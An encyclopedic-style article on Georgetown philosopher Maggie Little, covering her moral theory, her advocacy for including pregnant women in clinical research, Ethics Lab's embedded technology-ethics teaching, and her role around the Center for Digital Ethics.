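# Maggie Little's Work and Public Views on AI Ethics at Georgetown University

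## From moral theory to bioethics: Little's work before Ethics Lab

Maggie Little, who also publishes as Margaret Olivia Little, is a moral philosopher and bioethicist at Georgetown University. According to the *Leadership* page of the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, Georgetown's bioethics institute, she holds the Francis J. McNamara, Jr. Chair of Philosophy and is a senior research scholar at the institute. She also directs Ethics Lab, a team of philosophers and designers that she founded at Georgetown in 2014. She is an affiliate faculty member of the university's Center for Digital Ethics, which Laura DeNardis directs.

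Little was a Rhodes Scholar and has a BPhil from Oxford and a PhD from the University of California, Berkeley, according to Ethics Lab's profile, *Maggie Little*. She joined the Georgetown faculty in 1994, according to the Georgetown Global Health Institute, and directed the Kennedy Institute from July 2009 to June 2018. Under her direction, the institute launched what it calls the world's first open online course introducing bioethics in April 2014, started an annual campus event on a single bioethical issue, and tried out undergraduate courses that used the methods of design studios. The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities also gave the institute its Cornerstone Award for helping to shape the field while she was director, according to the institute's *KIE Announces New Francis J. McNamara, Jr. Chair*.

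Data ethics was a late addition to Little's listed interests. When she spoke at Washington and Lee University in November 2017, the Mudd Center's *Maggie Little* gave her subjects as reproduction, the ethics of clinical research and the structure of moral theory. Her current Georgetown profiles list those three and data ethics.

### Moral rules that have exceptions

Philosophers disagree about whether morality rests on principles. Generalists think it does, whether there are many principles (keep your promises, do not steal) or a single master rule. Particularists deny it. Their main argument is that the same fact can count differently in different situations. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the fact that a remark would be funny can be a reason to make it, a reason to keep quiet, or no reason either way. Jonathan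 Dancy, who has defended the most radical form of particularism, thinks almost any consideration can vary in this way, even justice or courage.

In 2000 Little and Brad Hooker, a critic of particularism, edited *Moral Particularism*, a collection with chapters by both supporters and critics of the view. Little's chapter, "Moral Generalities Revisited", takes a more moderate position than Dancy's. She rejects moral principles without exceptions but still holds that there are true and useful generalizations about right and wrong.

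There is good reason to keep moral generalizations. If any fact could matter in some context, and none has to matter in every context, then pain looks no more closely tied to morality than the color of someone's shoelaces. McKeever and Ridge, in *Turning on Default Reasons*, warn that particularism threatens to "flatten the moral landscape" in this way. So Little needed to explain how a generalization can have many exceptions and still be informative. She and the philosopher Mark Lance developed an answer in several papers, including "Defending Moral Particularism" (2006) and a very similar chapter from 2008, "From Particularism to Defeasibility in Ethics". They use the term "defeasible generalization" for one that holds unless something defeats it.

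One of their examples is the sentence "fish eggs turn into fish". Lance and Little propose that it describes what happens in certain "privileged" conditions, the ones that show what sort of thing a fish egg is. These conditions may be rare. Most fish eggs never become fish, because predators eat them or pollution kills them. Yet nobody takes the sentence to be false, so it cannot be a claim about what usually happens. Nor is it the empty claim that fish eggs turn into fish except when they don't. Privileged conditions are distinctive in that success and failure call for different explanations. We explain why an egg never hatched by finding what got in the way, but to explain why one did hatch, we need only say that it was a fish egg.

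Lance and Little hold that pain is bad in the same defeasible sense. Their exception is the pain of an athletic challenge, which may not be bad at all. On his blog, Peter Levine quotes their 2008 chapter's argument that athletic challenges have the meaning they do only because pain is "paradigmatically bad-making". If pain were a neutral sensation, like warmth, a runner would prove nothing by enduring it. The generalization that pain is bad therefore helps explain its own exception, which a statistical rule of thumb could not do.

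Lying works similarly, with more than one kind of exception. If a murderer at the door asks where your friend is hiding, you have a strong reason to lie. In a game where deception is part of the fun, the rule against lying loses its point. Lance and Little do not think anyone could list all such conditions. Recognizing them is a practical skill, which they compare to understanding matches. Someone who understands matches knows roughly when one will light and does not waste them where there is no hope of lighting one. Even people in a watery Atlantis could use the concept if they moved to the Australian outback.

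The weak point in Lance and Little's account is its appeal to "privileged" conditions. Tsu (2009), in *How the Ceteris Paribus Principles of Morality Lie*, argues that lying has no nature for such conditions to reveal. No one can isolate a lie from the liar, the motive, the person who hears it and the consequences in the way a biologist can isolate a fish egg in a clean tank. Tsu's counterexample is a Taiwanese card game called Bluffing, in which lying is not even slightly wrong. The example seems to merit less weight than Tsu gives it, because Tsu takes Lance and Little to hold that lying always counts against an act, whereas their treatment of pain plainly allows that some pain is not bad in any respect.

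Tsu's other objection is harder to answer. If rare conditions can be the privileged ones, someone could pick out the rare cases in which lying is right and call those privileged. Lance and Little can reply that we need to explain what justified a justified lie, but not what made an ordinary wrongful lie wrong. But a person who doubts that lying is wrong by nature will probably doubt that difference too. Levine accepts the account for pain and lying but not for love. He argues that people are biased in love's favor, so a standing presumption that love is good would mislead them. He thinks it is safer to say that love nearly always matters morally, and to decide how it matters from the details of the case.

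Hooker objects on practical grounds that people who cooperate need to predict one another and be willing to act on the prediction. You can plan around someone who keeps promises on principle, but someone who decides every case on its merits may conclude, on the day, that this promise should be broken. Other generalists also worry about trust, because people who judge case by case can favor their own interests without noticing. A rule adopted before the temptation arose makes this harder.

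Dancy replies that people can judge case by case and still be predictable, and that the remedy for self-serving judgment is to look at the case again as hard as one can. That offers little reassurance about people who are already fooling themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the dispute as partly empirical and cites research from other fields in which rules often did better than expert judgment. It also notes that principles with enough qualifications may not make people easier to predict, which is a problem for Hooker's side.

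Lance and Little's version seems less vulnerable to Hooker's criticism than Dancy's. Someone who presumes that lying is wrong unless something defeats that presumption will normally tell the truth, and other people can rely on that. But they can't foresee how she will judge unusual cases.

### Research with pregnant women

The clearest example of Little's bioethics is an argument she made with Anne Drapkin Lyerly, a physician and bioethicist now at the University of North Carolina, and Ruth Faden of Johns Hopkins. It started when Lyerly was on an ethics review board, one of the committees that must approve research on people. Researchers testing a vaginal microbicide against HIV told the board that many of their participants were getting pregnant, and asked how hard they could push contraception. Lyerly wanted to know why pregnant women couldn't take part, since they would obviously be among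 the product's users if it worked. In The Medicine Maker's *Pregnant Patients Deserve Better*, she recalls that she made little progress with this question. Some board members said their job was to protect people from the harms of research, not to ensure fair access to its benefits. Others thought it too ethically complex, or simply wrong, to expose pregnant women to the risks.

The three published their reply in 2008 and launched the Second Wave Initiative in April 2009 at a two-day workshop attended by leaders from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The "first wave" was the campaign that led Congress in 1993 to require NIH-funded research to include women. Research still included few pregnant women, although an Institute of Medicine committee recommended in 1994 that researchers presume them eligible.

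*The Second Wave* (Lyerly, Little and Faden, 2008) gives four reasons for including pregnant women in clinical research: they need treatments that work, fetuses need drugs that are safe, doctors' reluctance to prescribe also causes harm, and justice requires fair access to the benefits of research. The founders of the Second Wave Initiative each presented part of this argument at an NIH forum in October 2010. *Enrolling Pregnant Women* (2011), from the NIH Office of Research on Women's Health, summarizes the forum.

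On treatment, Little told the forum that more than 500,000 pregnant women in the United States face serious illness each year, and that the FDA had approved only 12 drugs for use in pregnancy, all of them to prevent premature labor or ease labor pain. For anything else, doctors were prescribing drugs outside their approved uses, and they often guessed at the dose because pregnancy changes how the body handles drugs. Lyerly gave the example of amoxicillin, an antibiotic known to be safe in pregnancy. US health authorities recommended it for pregnant women during the anthrax scare, but a later study found that their bodies process the drug too fast for it to reach a protective level, so the advice would probably have left them unprotected in an attack.

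Thalidomide, which caused major birth defects after its European approval in the 1950s, made researchers wary of including pregnant women in studies for decades. Lyerly saw it as a reason to include them. The injured children's mothers had not been in a trial. They took a drug that its makers had put on sale without adequate research, and studying it in pregnant women beforehand could have limited the damage. When pregnant women are kept out of research, fetuses are still exposed to drugs, but later, in many more women, and without systematic monitoring.

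Little's own talk was mostly about reluctance to treat illness during pregnancy. In one case, a woman 15 weeks pregnant arrived at a hospital with signs of a ruptured appendix. The radiologist refused to do a CT scan because she was pregnant, though clinical guidelines recommended one. She got the scan 18 hours later, after hospital lawyers had stepped in. By then she was septic, and she lost the pregnancy. Another woman, who had severe depression, stopped her medication for the sake of the fetus, though she had done the same in her first pregnancy and ended up in the hospital. A third was told to wait until after delivery for a biopsy of a suspicious mole. It was a melanoma, and it spread while she waited.

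Little argued that doctors, patients and the public focus on the risks of intervening and overlook the risks of doing nothing. She proposed first asking how a pregnant woman would be treated if she were not pregnant, and departing from that only for a reason. This resembles her moral theory, in which general rules have exceptions that need explaining, though she draws no such connection in the NIH summary of her talk.

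The three cases support the call for more research less directly than they seem to. The guidelines already favored the scan, plenty of information existed on the safety of older antidepressants, and there was no evidence that a biopsy posed a risk. The problem was a habit of caution that ignored the available evidence, and new trials alone might not change that habit. Faden made a related point at the same forum, arguing that official advice to pregnant women tends to stay strict even after research suggests it could be relaxed.

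Faden's main subject was justice. Pregnant women help pay for medical research like everyone else but benefit less from it, and enrolling more of them would not resolve this if the studies did not examine their health. The practical conclusion of the 2008 paper is that whoever excludes pregnant women from research should have to justify it. Review boards were instead asking researchers to justify including them, while researchers could leave them out without giving a reason.

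The main objection to drug trials in pregnancy is that they may injure a fetus, which cannot consent. Legal liability, which Little called the "elephant in the room", adds to the problem. About 3 in 100 babies have a birth abnormality whether or not their mothers join a study, so any large trial will include some, and a sponsor may struggle to show that its drug was not the cause.

She and her colleagues had a strong reply in some cases, since many useful studies add no risk to the fetus. For example, researchers can measure the drug level in a blood sample from a woman who is already on a medication. Little pointed to the National Children's Study, which was to enroll 100,000 pregnant women and draw their blood anyway. Asking them a couple of extra questions about their last dose would have produced valuable data. Boards had even kept pregnant women out of questionnaire studies, which fear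 of fetal harm can't explain.

The reply is less developed for trials of new drugs with a real chance of harming a fetus. Little accepted that the interests of woman and fetus can conflict and said the field needed a framework for such trade-offs. This was why she called pregnant women a "complex" population instead of a "vulnerable" one. On liability, the panel admitted that 30 years of discussion had produced no compensation system for research injuries, and saw little hope for one limited to pregnancy.

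Some of the rules have since changed in the way they wanted. The initiative's lobbying got language on the issue into a House committee report on the 2010 federal budget, according to the University of North Carolina's *Second Wave Initiative* (2017). In 2017 the US government dropped pregnant women from its list of vulnerable research populations. But *The ethics of exclusion* (Singh, Moodley and colleagues, 2022), which Little co-wrote, reports that trials of new HIV drugs still routinely excluded pregnant and breastfeeding women, and often made participants who became pregnant stop taking the study drug. The paper proposes letting a participant who becomes pregnant stay on the drug if she consents again and the likely benefit to her outweighs the risks.

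The pattern extends beyond HIV. Shankar, Hazfiarini and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging disciplinary siloes*, reviewed the literature up to February 2024 and found that exclusion persists despite calls to end it. Part of the explanation may be commercial. According to *Breaking the Cycle* (2025), drug companies see financial and reputational risk in departing from a cautious norm that everyone else follows.

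## Ethics Lab and its way of teaching technology ethics

Ethics Lab grew out of an experiment in teaching bioethics. While Little directed the Kennedy Institute, she and the architect Ann Pendleton-Jullian taught a class in which eleven undergraduates worked in teams on medical error. In The Hoya's *Engaging Bioethics*, the two explain that most avoidable errors come from badly coordinated systems rather than incompetent doctors. Law, hospital culture and moral theory all bear on the problem, and a method suited to one tends to miss the others, so the students learned to diagram and sketch as well as analyze policy. In other early classes, according to Georgetown University's *Ethics Lab*, students made physical objects, which outside experts critiqued several times a semester.

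These classes began in 2012, which The Georgetown Voice's *Ethics labs, ivory towers, and the philosophy of change* (2020) gives as the Lab's founding year. The Lab dates itself from 2014 and describes a three-year trial phase in which the team developed its courses. In 2017, with a gift from Chandler and Paul Tagliabue, it started Engaging Ethics to bring exercises into other professors' courses. The program reached about 350 students in 25 classes over two years, in subjects from chemistry to international relations.

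Ethics Lab's team grew in 2021–22, when it added a designer and a postdoctoral philosopher, doubled its faculty fellowships and took on eight student fellows. Little told Ethics Lab that she wanted enough capacity to "keep saying 'yes' when the world comes to us". The team has since shrunk, and Ethics Lab's *Our Team* now lists three people: Little, the philosopher Joel de Lara and a senior fellow, Jason Farr. The Lab still calls itself a team of philosophers and designers, although none of the three has a title in design.

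Ethics Lab names five funding partners: the Gates Foundation, Omidyar Network, the Sloan Foundation, Schmidt Futures and Mozilla. Individual donors have included Silicon Valley venture capitalists and Facebook's chief financial officer, according to The Georgetown Voice. Little told the paper that the Lab runs on "soft money", so its future depends on fundraising. Karen Stohr, another Georgetown philosopher, was glad that someone was paying for research on AI ethics, but warned that money can unintentionally shape which questions philosophers ask. The Voice also reported that technology companies mostly ask ethicists to fix a product and seldom ask whether it should exist. Its article gives no example of a donor influencing the Lab's teaching.

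### Why put ethics inside technical courses

Embedded ethics means teaching ethics through exercises inside technical courses. Ethics Lab argues that one ethics class is not enough, and that ethics should be "woven into the fabric" of a student's major. A philosopher from the Lab and the course's professor design and lead each exercise together. The Lab wants students to do such exercises repeatedly throughout the major.

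Part of the case is practical. Computer science degrees have little room for extra courses, as *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022) points out, and a single ethics course unconnected to the rest of the degree is unlikely to have a lasting effect. Some scholars also worry that if students are taught ethics in a different room by a different teacher, they may conclude that it isn't part of computer science. The Lab still teaches several separate courses of its own, though.

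The Lab's largest test of the approach was a project funded by the Responsible Computer Science Challenge, a competition that Mozilla ran with three other funders. According to Mozilla's *$2.4 Million in Prizes for Schools Teaching Ethics Alongside Computer Science*, the first round supported 17 projects with up to $150,000 each. Georgetown's project placed the Lab's philosophers and designers in three courses: Introduction to Algorithms, Advanced Programming and Introduction to Artificial Intelligence. In Georgetown University's *Ethics to Become Key Part of Georgetown Computer Science Curriculum*, Little said the aim was to prepare students for "the real-world scenarios they'll inevitably face in the workforce". She hoped the computer science professors would eventually teach the ethics parts without the Lab.

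### An exercise in an AI course

Mark Maloof's Introduction to Artificial Intelligence had three of these sessions in fall 2019. Elizabeth Edenberg, then the Lab's senior ethicist, led or co-led all of them. Ethics Lab's *Students Engage in Ethical Perspectives of AI* describes the first.

Before class, each student picked an AI tool and analyzed its aims, advantages and drawbacks. They chose medical software, criminal justice tools, programs that fight misinformation, and face and voice recognition. In class they worked in groups and first stated what problem each tool was meant to solve and what AI improved or made worse. Next they took the published criticisms of each tool and asked whether each one was about the design, the input data, the labels people had given the data, the output, or how people interpreted the output. This step seems the most useful for a future engineer, who needs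 to know where bias enters a system to fix it.

Some of the problems they found had no technical fix, such as a patient's need, when receiving a serious diagnosis, for emotional care that a machine may not be able to give. The last step was to ask what computer scientists owe the people their systems affect, and what they and others could do. Students suggested paying users for their data, being more open about data collection, getting managers and investors to take ethics more seriously, and improving the data used to train AI. Maloof said that better training data does not always work.

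In the second session, pairs of students designed an algorithm to help Georgetown decide whom to admit. They had to state its objective, decide how much of the process it should handle, and choose and rank the traits it would consider. Ethics Lab's *Students Discuss Algorithm Design* reports that they disagreed from the start about the objective. Some wanted to narrow a large pool quickly, others to give rejected applicants a second look, and others to find the strongest candidates within each geographic or demographic group. Many were wary of scoring traits like grit but comfortable with test scores, until Maloof pointed out that students from richer ZIP codes tend to have higher SAT scores. The session also encouraged students to consider when not to use a technology, which partly addresses the concern raised in the Voice about ethicists who only fix products.

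For the third session, each student designed an AI tool for a social problem, and classmates looked for ways it could go wrong. One tool would predict who was at risk of homelessness, and the group saw that lenders could use its predictions to deny those people loans. According to Ethics Lab's *Students Envision an AI Tool*, one student then asked how much responsible programming anyone can do in an entry-level job. Classmates answered that a junior programmer can still think about the effects of the work and consult experts. Edenberg added that raising questions, even without answers, can gradually change a company's culture. That may be true, but it's a lot to ask of a junior employee on a tight deadline.

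Another exercise, Inclusive HCI (human-computer interaction), came from Ray Essick's Advanced Programming course. It combines individual homework with a group activity in class. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Inclusive HCI Exercise* (2023), it aims to "dispel the myth of the universal user". Students look for design features that exclude some people. One student said in Ethics Lab's *Mozilla Responsible CS Grant* that they had used Wikipedia for at least ten years but had never before considered how a person with a visual impairment would navigate the site. Professors at Wellesley College and Prairie View A&M University tested the exercise, and the Lab revised it and put it online for anyone to use.

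The method also works outside computer science. For a School of Foreign Service course on democracy, the Lab ran an exercise in which students mapped who a problem affects and who holds power over it. The instructor, Kyla Fullenwider, had previously done a simpler version late in the course. She says in Ethics Lab's *"Design for Democracy" students interrogate relationships of power, vulnerability, and trust* that she moved it earlier so that students would face the ethical questions before settling on solutions.

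### Courses on AI

The Lab began teaching Ethical Challenges of AI in fall 2022 and Ethics of AI and Health in fall 2023. The latest schedule on Ethics Lab's *Courses* page is for fall 2024:

| Course | Teacher | Main questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical Challenges of AI | Minji Jang | Opaque algorithms in credit and justice, AI weapons, robot caregivers, whether AI could be conscious, the risks of superintelligence |
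| Ethics of AI and Health | Joel de Lara | Biased algorithms, surveillance of patients, loss of human care, unequal access |
| Intro to Tech, Ethics, and Society | Shannon Brick | Discrimination, privacy, explaining and governing opaque systems |
| Intro to Environmental Ethics | Jason Farr | Not an AI course |

The Lab offered the third of these with Georgetown's undergraduate Technology, Ethics, and Society program. Little did not teach any of the four. Each course includes creative exercises and a team project, continuing the studio approach of the early bioethics classes. The health course is also the entry point to an Ethics of AI and Health Initiative, coordinated by de Lara, which offers further courses and embedded exercises.

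### Workshops for future policymakers

Little has also taken the method to people starting careers in government. She and Jason Matheny, the founding director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), won $85,991 from the Public Interest Technology University Network, a group of 21 colleges and universities. The Hoya described their proposal as a study of how to integrate ethics into the governance of AI. The money paid for three workshops for fellows from CSET, the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and TechCongress, a program that trains people for careers in technology policy.

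The first workshop, in March 2020, used a case about bias in hiring software. At the second, that November, participants advised on a fictional request from US Central Command to use a swarm of hundreds of drones that could find and attack targets on their own. They listed the risks and uncertainties, named the values behind their judgments, and recommended whether to allow the swarm and on what conditions. Little, who co-hosted, told them that a concrete example could show "where values can get embedded and where there are ubiquitous tradeoffs", and that they could then consider which frameworks would help. The Lab also teaches undergraduates this way, starting with the case and looking for the framework afterward.

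The third, in May 2021, was about a city police department that wanted access to a private facial recognition database. Participants answered with either "Yes, but only if" or "No, and here's why". The organizers then changed the customer to the government of a large non-democratic country, to see how the political setting affected the answers.

Ethics Lab quotes two people on the value of the series, both of whom helped run it. Mark Hanin, a postdoctoral fellow at the Lab, called it a "great concept study", and CSET's director of analysis said it was particularly useful to CSET's researchers. Neither comment shows whether the fellows later made better decisions about AI.

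### Does embedded ethics work?

Ethics Lab does not appear to have published a formal evaluation of its teaching. Its *Strengthening Connections Between Ethics & Computer Science at Georgetown* comes closest, with informal feedback from the first year of the Mozilla project. Students were enthusiastic about concrete cases, closer links between the ethical and technical material, and more frequent discussion. Essick said the sessions improved every semester. The Lab's figures measure activity, such as the more than 200 students it reached in the first stage of the Mozilla grant and the 68,357 Post-it notes counted in an early report.

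Evaluations at other universities are therefore the best available guide. *Embedded EthiCS* (2018) reports that over 80% of students in every course in Harvard's pilot found the sessions interesting, though students can find a session interesting without learning much from it.

Horton and colleagues at the University of Toronto ran a better test in 2022. They added two modules on COVID-19 contact tracing to a computer science course, had students argue for assigned viewpoints, such as those of health workers or people worried about privacy, and surveyed them before and after. Students in a different course got no modules, according to *Notes on: 'Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses'*. Those who took the modules became more interested in ethics and more confident handling ethical issues.

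A 2023 follow-up is more relevant to the Lab's claim that ethics should run through a whole major. The first module again raised students' confidence, but additional modules in the same semester didn't raise it further. Confidence fell between semesters, and a new module in a later course brought it back up. These results support spreading ethics across a degree more than putting three or four sessions into one course, as Georgetown did with Maloof and Essick, though later sessions may teach things that a confidence survey doesn't measure.

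Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, asked 464 US computing students and professionals whether they had completed a course in computing ethics or professionalism. Respondents who had completed one scored higher on some measures of ethical reflection and of confidence in their ability to act. They also believed more strongly that technology alone can solve social problems, which is close to the opposite of what such courses are meant to teach. The survey can't show that the courses caused either difference, and it covered only dedicated courses, not embedded modules. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with exercises like Maloof's third session, where every student had to address a social problem with an AI tool.

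The most serious doubt is whether any of this changes what people do. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) studied the job searches of 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, all from schools that taught some AI ethics. Respondents named the companies they had applied to, ranked what mattered to them in a job, and then rated their concern about five issues, including military use of their work and invasion of privacy. If their answers conflicted, for example if someone troubled by military work had applied to Amazon, the researchers asked them to explain.

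Most students put pay, location and workplace culture ahead of ethical issues. Many who had concerns applied anyway, saying they needed the money or that every employer had ethical problems. One said they would "take an internship from Satan" to avoid homelessness. The study had no comparison group without ethics teaching, so these students might have cared even less about ethics without it. The sample was also small and self-selected, but volunteers tend to be more socially engaged than average, which makes the low ranking of ethics more striking.

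Horton, of the University of Toronto's team, told the university that former students who had modules in only one or two courses are better at spotting ethical issues in their jobs, and that the modules help them deal with those issues. This is closer to evidence of conduct than an end-of-term survey, although Horton leads the program's own assessments. Few researchers have watched people apply what they learned. For theoretical computer science, *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) reports no test of whether ethics sessions improve students' reasoning even in their later technical courses.

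One could also reply that choice of employer is the wrong test, since a module on accessible design could make someone a more careful programmer at a company they have doubts about. This fits what the Lab teaches, but it raises again the question Maloof's student asked about entry-level jobs. Abdalla and colleagues cite research in which software engineers saw an ethical problem but lacked the power to address it, and a better exercise would not have given them that power.

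*Ethics Training Agents* (2026) reviews earlier criticism that modules are hard to extend across a whole curriculum and that ethics teaching often treats each problem as having one correct answer. The second criticism hardly applies to Georgetown's exercises, in which students disagreed even about the purpose of an admissions algorithm. But a team of three would find it hard to extend the exercises across a curriculum unless professors take them over, as Little hoped.

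## The Center for Digital Ethics and Little's part in it

Georgetown's Center for Digital Ethics studies the moral questions that data, algorithms, AI and online platforms raise. Its researchers come from computer science, law, data science, the social sciences and the humanities. Georgetown established it in 2022, and Laura DeNardis, a scholar of internet governance, became its first director in 2023. Little's clearest contribution was to the undergraduate program that Georgetown built at the same time. There seems to be no published evidence that she helped plan the Center itself.

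### Full classes and a large gift

Little was a founding co-chair of Tech and Society, a network of Georgetown centers that began in 2019, according to The Hoya (2022). It linked existing centers on technology law, privacy, data, social innovation and security. In Georgetown University's *Tech and Society Week*, the provost described the network's task as addressing the mismatch between the speed of technological change and society's norms, regulations and laws.

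In Georgetown University's *$10.5M gift supports efforts to prepare ethical technologists and policymakers*, Little said that interest in the technology courses Ethics Lab was already teaching "led us to want to create" the new undergraduate program. Faculty and students had been eager for such courses for four years, she said, and early ones like Social Media and Divided Democracy always drew more students than they had seats for. A computer science student in Data Ethics told her "this should be a required class for everybody in computer science".

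She was referring to the Technology, Ethics, and Society program (TES), not the Center. Full classes are good evidence that some students wanted the subject, but students who choose a data ethics course are not typical computer science majors.

Donors were paying for the new courses before the largest gift became public. When Little received the McNamara Chair in 2021, she told the Kennedy Institute of Ethics that Kathy and Bob Hugin, who funded the chair, had also paid for the Lab to be "an engine of new courses" for a planned TES minor.

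In January 2022 Georgetown announced a $10.5 million gift from an anonymous alumna and her husband. It put $5 million toward a new Technology, Ethics, and Society Chair and $5 million toward scholarships. The remaining $500,000 went to Ethics Lab to design and try out the undergraduate programs, including five courses that would count toward a major and minor. The donors said that Georgetown's theology and philosophy courses had inspired them, and they saw the Kennedy Institute and Ethics Lab as part of the same tradition.

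Georgetown has since described the source of the $500,000 differently. Georgetown University's *Technology, Ethics, and Society Program* credits the launch of TES to a gift of that size from an anonymous alumnus who was a Silicon Valley technology executive. This could be the same money or a second gift of the same amount.

Little gave two reasons why Georgetown should teach technology ethics: technology is "revolutionizing society", which she called one of the biggest moral challenges students will meet, and Georgetown has a long history of preparing undergraduates for such challenges. The first reason applies to any university. Georgetown's history is a reason to expect it to teach the subject well, but experience in bioethics may not carry over to teaching programmers.

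She also told The Hoya that the new programs were unusual because computer science and humanities students would "jointly explore key issues in responsible tech". The Lab's exercises inside computer science courses could not easily offer this, since most students there were studying the same subject.

### Who built the undergraduate program

TES started in fall 2022 with a major and a concentration in Computer Science, Ethics, and Society, and an interdisciplinary minor. Little was one of several people behind it. Meg Leta Jones, a professor in Georgetown's Communication, Culture, and Technology program, helped design it and, like Little, pointed to student demand. In *Cluster Hire*, an email to other scholars, the English professor Amanda Phillips (2021) mentioned a working group that was putting the program together.

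Ethics Lab also asked its student fellows for ideas at an event it called a "Bad Idea Lounge". It published a picture of the whiteboard, on which one student had written "how much tech vs ethics? can I customize it?"

By June 2023 Little had a supporting role. Georgetown was looking for an associate director for TES, and its job posting, *Assistant Teaching Professor of Communications, Culture, and Technology*, named Jones as the new hire's supervisor and Little as an additional mentor. Applicants could send questions to either of them. The new hire could also be affiliated with Ethics Lab or the Center. DeNardis has directed the undergraduate program too, according to *Laura DeNardis*, a profile from the Quello Center at Michigan State University.

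TES now has 80 students, roughly 1% of Georgetown's more than 7,000 undergraduates, though others can take its courses without joining. Little had said she wanted "any student" to understand the technological world better and have moral tools for dealing with it. A new certificate in AI, open to any student in the College of Arts & Sciences from fall 2026, may reach more students. It covers the science of AI, its ethics and governance, and its uses. DeNardis was on the faculty team that launched it.

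### The Center and its first director

The Center came separately out of the university's plans for its ethics institutes. In Georgetown University's *A Network for Practical Ethics*, the provost wrote that an external review had praised the university's past work in practical ethics and started a discussion about how to extend it. The result was a network of four centers: the Kennedy Institute, a center for clinical bioethics, an environmental justice program and the new Center for Digital Ethics. Ethics Lab is not one of the four. The centers' directors lead the network.

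The provost, Robert Groves, announced the Center together with a "cluster hire", a joint search for three professors who would help build it. Two would hold endowed chairs, the third would be an assistant professor, and all three would also be research professors in the Center. The search opened on November 12, 2021, according to Georgetown University's *Assistant Professor* (2021). Later that month Phillips wrote that the Center was "still very much figuring out its identity" and that the new hires would probably set the tone.

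One of the three posts was the Technology, Ethics, and Society Chair, which the $10.5 million gift paid for and DeNardis took up in July 2022. Georgetown University's *Leading the conversation on technology, ethics, and society* names the chair as one purpose of the gift and DeNardis as its first holder. Georgetown advertised the post two months before it announced the gift, but the donors had probably already committed the money, since Groves said when he announced the search that philanthropy had made both endowed posts possible.

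DeNardis came from American University, where she had directed the Internet Governance Lab. She had earlier been executive director of Yale's Information Society Project. She has engineering degrees and a doctorate in science and technology studies, and her best-known books are about who controls the internet's technical infrastructure. When she arrived, the Center for Digital Ethics said she would "help start" it, at first as a research professor, and a year later she was its director.

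### Little's position

The Center for Digital Ethics' *People* page listed Little as one of 18 affiliate faculty in August 2026. The Center's five faculty leaders are DeNardis, Jones, Will Fleisher, Cal Newport and Yoshi Kohno, a computer security researcher who joined Georgetown in 2025. All but Kohno were on the Center's earlier list of founding faculty, and Little was already an affiliate then.

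Little may have had an informal part in planning the Center. In Georgetown University's *A Center on Digital Ethics*, Groves credited the idea to "a set of faculty" who saw a chance to define a new field, but he named none of them. Little has described Georgetown's work in much the same terms. The Center's search committee included someone from philosophy, her own department, but Georgetown University's *Multiple Faculty Positions in Support of Georgetown’s Interdisciplinary Initiatives* identified its members only by field. The contact for applicants was Mark Murphy. Little's work on TES doesn't settle whether she was involved either, because Phillips belonged to the TES working group but not to the Center's search committee.

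Little still directs Ethics Lab. The Tech & Society Initiative's *People* lists her on the 12-member steering committee of Tech and Society, but not in the network's separate core team. The Lab is less active than when it was helping to launch TES. The newest post on its blog, about guidance on HIV data and AI, dates from February 2025. The Lab still exists, though. The Emergent Ethics Network's *News and Events* lists a March 2026 lecture with Jason Farr and describes him as a fellow at "Ethics Lab, Kennedy Institute of Ethics".

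### Three statements of purpose

Little, Groves and DeNardis have each described what Georgetown is trying to do in digital ethics, and they emphasize different things.

On a page about why Ethics Lab exists, Little said that Georgetown was drawing on its culture of ethics, its "courage with hard conversations" and its innovative teaching to "help found the field of digital ethics". She did not mention the Center, so the statement is not evidence that she founded it or was speaking for it. The Lab offers two of the three things she named, difficult conversations and teaching.

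Groves, who ran the US Census Bureau before he became provost, was more interested in data and in jobs. He asked what the owners of personal data owe the people it describes, whether individuals have a civic duty to let others use their data for the common good, and who decides what counts as a good use. He rejected both destroying all personal data, which would lose its benefits, and making all of it public. The Center was to develop theory, courses and practical guidance. He hoped organizations would one day employ digital ethicists as hospitals employ bioethicists.

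DeNardis gave her version when she became director of the Center for Digital Ethics, and it is the only one of the three from someone in charge of the center. She listed original research, policy solutions, conceptual frameworks, public engagement, design work and education. In Georgetown University's *Laura DeNardis Named Director of the Center for Digital Ethics*, she said the goal was to "influence the design and governance decisions" that will shape human life for decades. She argued that the stakes have grown as digital technology has moved from screens into objects such as connected heart devices and environmental sensors. A failure can now threaten safety or the food supply, as well as privacy or speech.

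The three goals are compatible, and all include education in some form, but they suggest different tests of success. For Little, Georgetown would need to shape how people study and teach the subject. For Groves, employers would need to create a new kind of job. DeNardis's goal could be met without either, if the Center's research changed a technical standard or a law.

### Could digital ethicists work like hospital bioethicists?

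Groves bases the comparison on Georgetown's history. The Kennedy Institute's scholars wrote the basic text of bioethics, ran intensive workshops every year and worked day to day inside health care organizations. In Groves's view, this work helped create an academic field and a set of occupations.

Law and accreditation rules, as well as scholarship, helped bring bioethicists into hospitals. Congress required ethics review boards for much federally funded research in 1974, after the public learned that government researchers at Tuskegee had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Two years later, in the case of Karen Ann Quinlan, the New Jersey Supreme Court gave a hospital ethics committee a role in deciding whether doctors could withdraw her ventilator. In the early 1990s, the main US hospital accreditor began requiring hospitals to have a way to handle ethical problems in patient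 care.

Technology companies have fewer such reasons. An American software company needs no accreditation, and its engineers need no license that they could lose for misconduct. Doctors also have recognized duties to each patient, and the patient or family can ask for an ethics consultation. A product team may make one decision that affects millions of users, none of whom is there to object. A company's own ethicist can advise against a launch, but the company usually doesn't have to follow the advice.

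A defender of the analogy could answer that hospitals also had few of these requirements in 1970. Groves says that the Kennedy Institute's ethical frameworks led to laws, regulations and practices. On this view, digital ethics is at an early stage, and it makes sense to develop the ideas before anyone is required to use them. Groves wanted the Center to produce evidence-based guidelines for people writing rules on data, which could eventually create the missing requirements. Hospitals also pay their own bioethicists, so being paid by the organization doesn't by itself make an ethicist useless.

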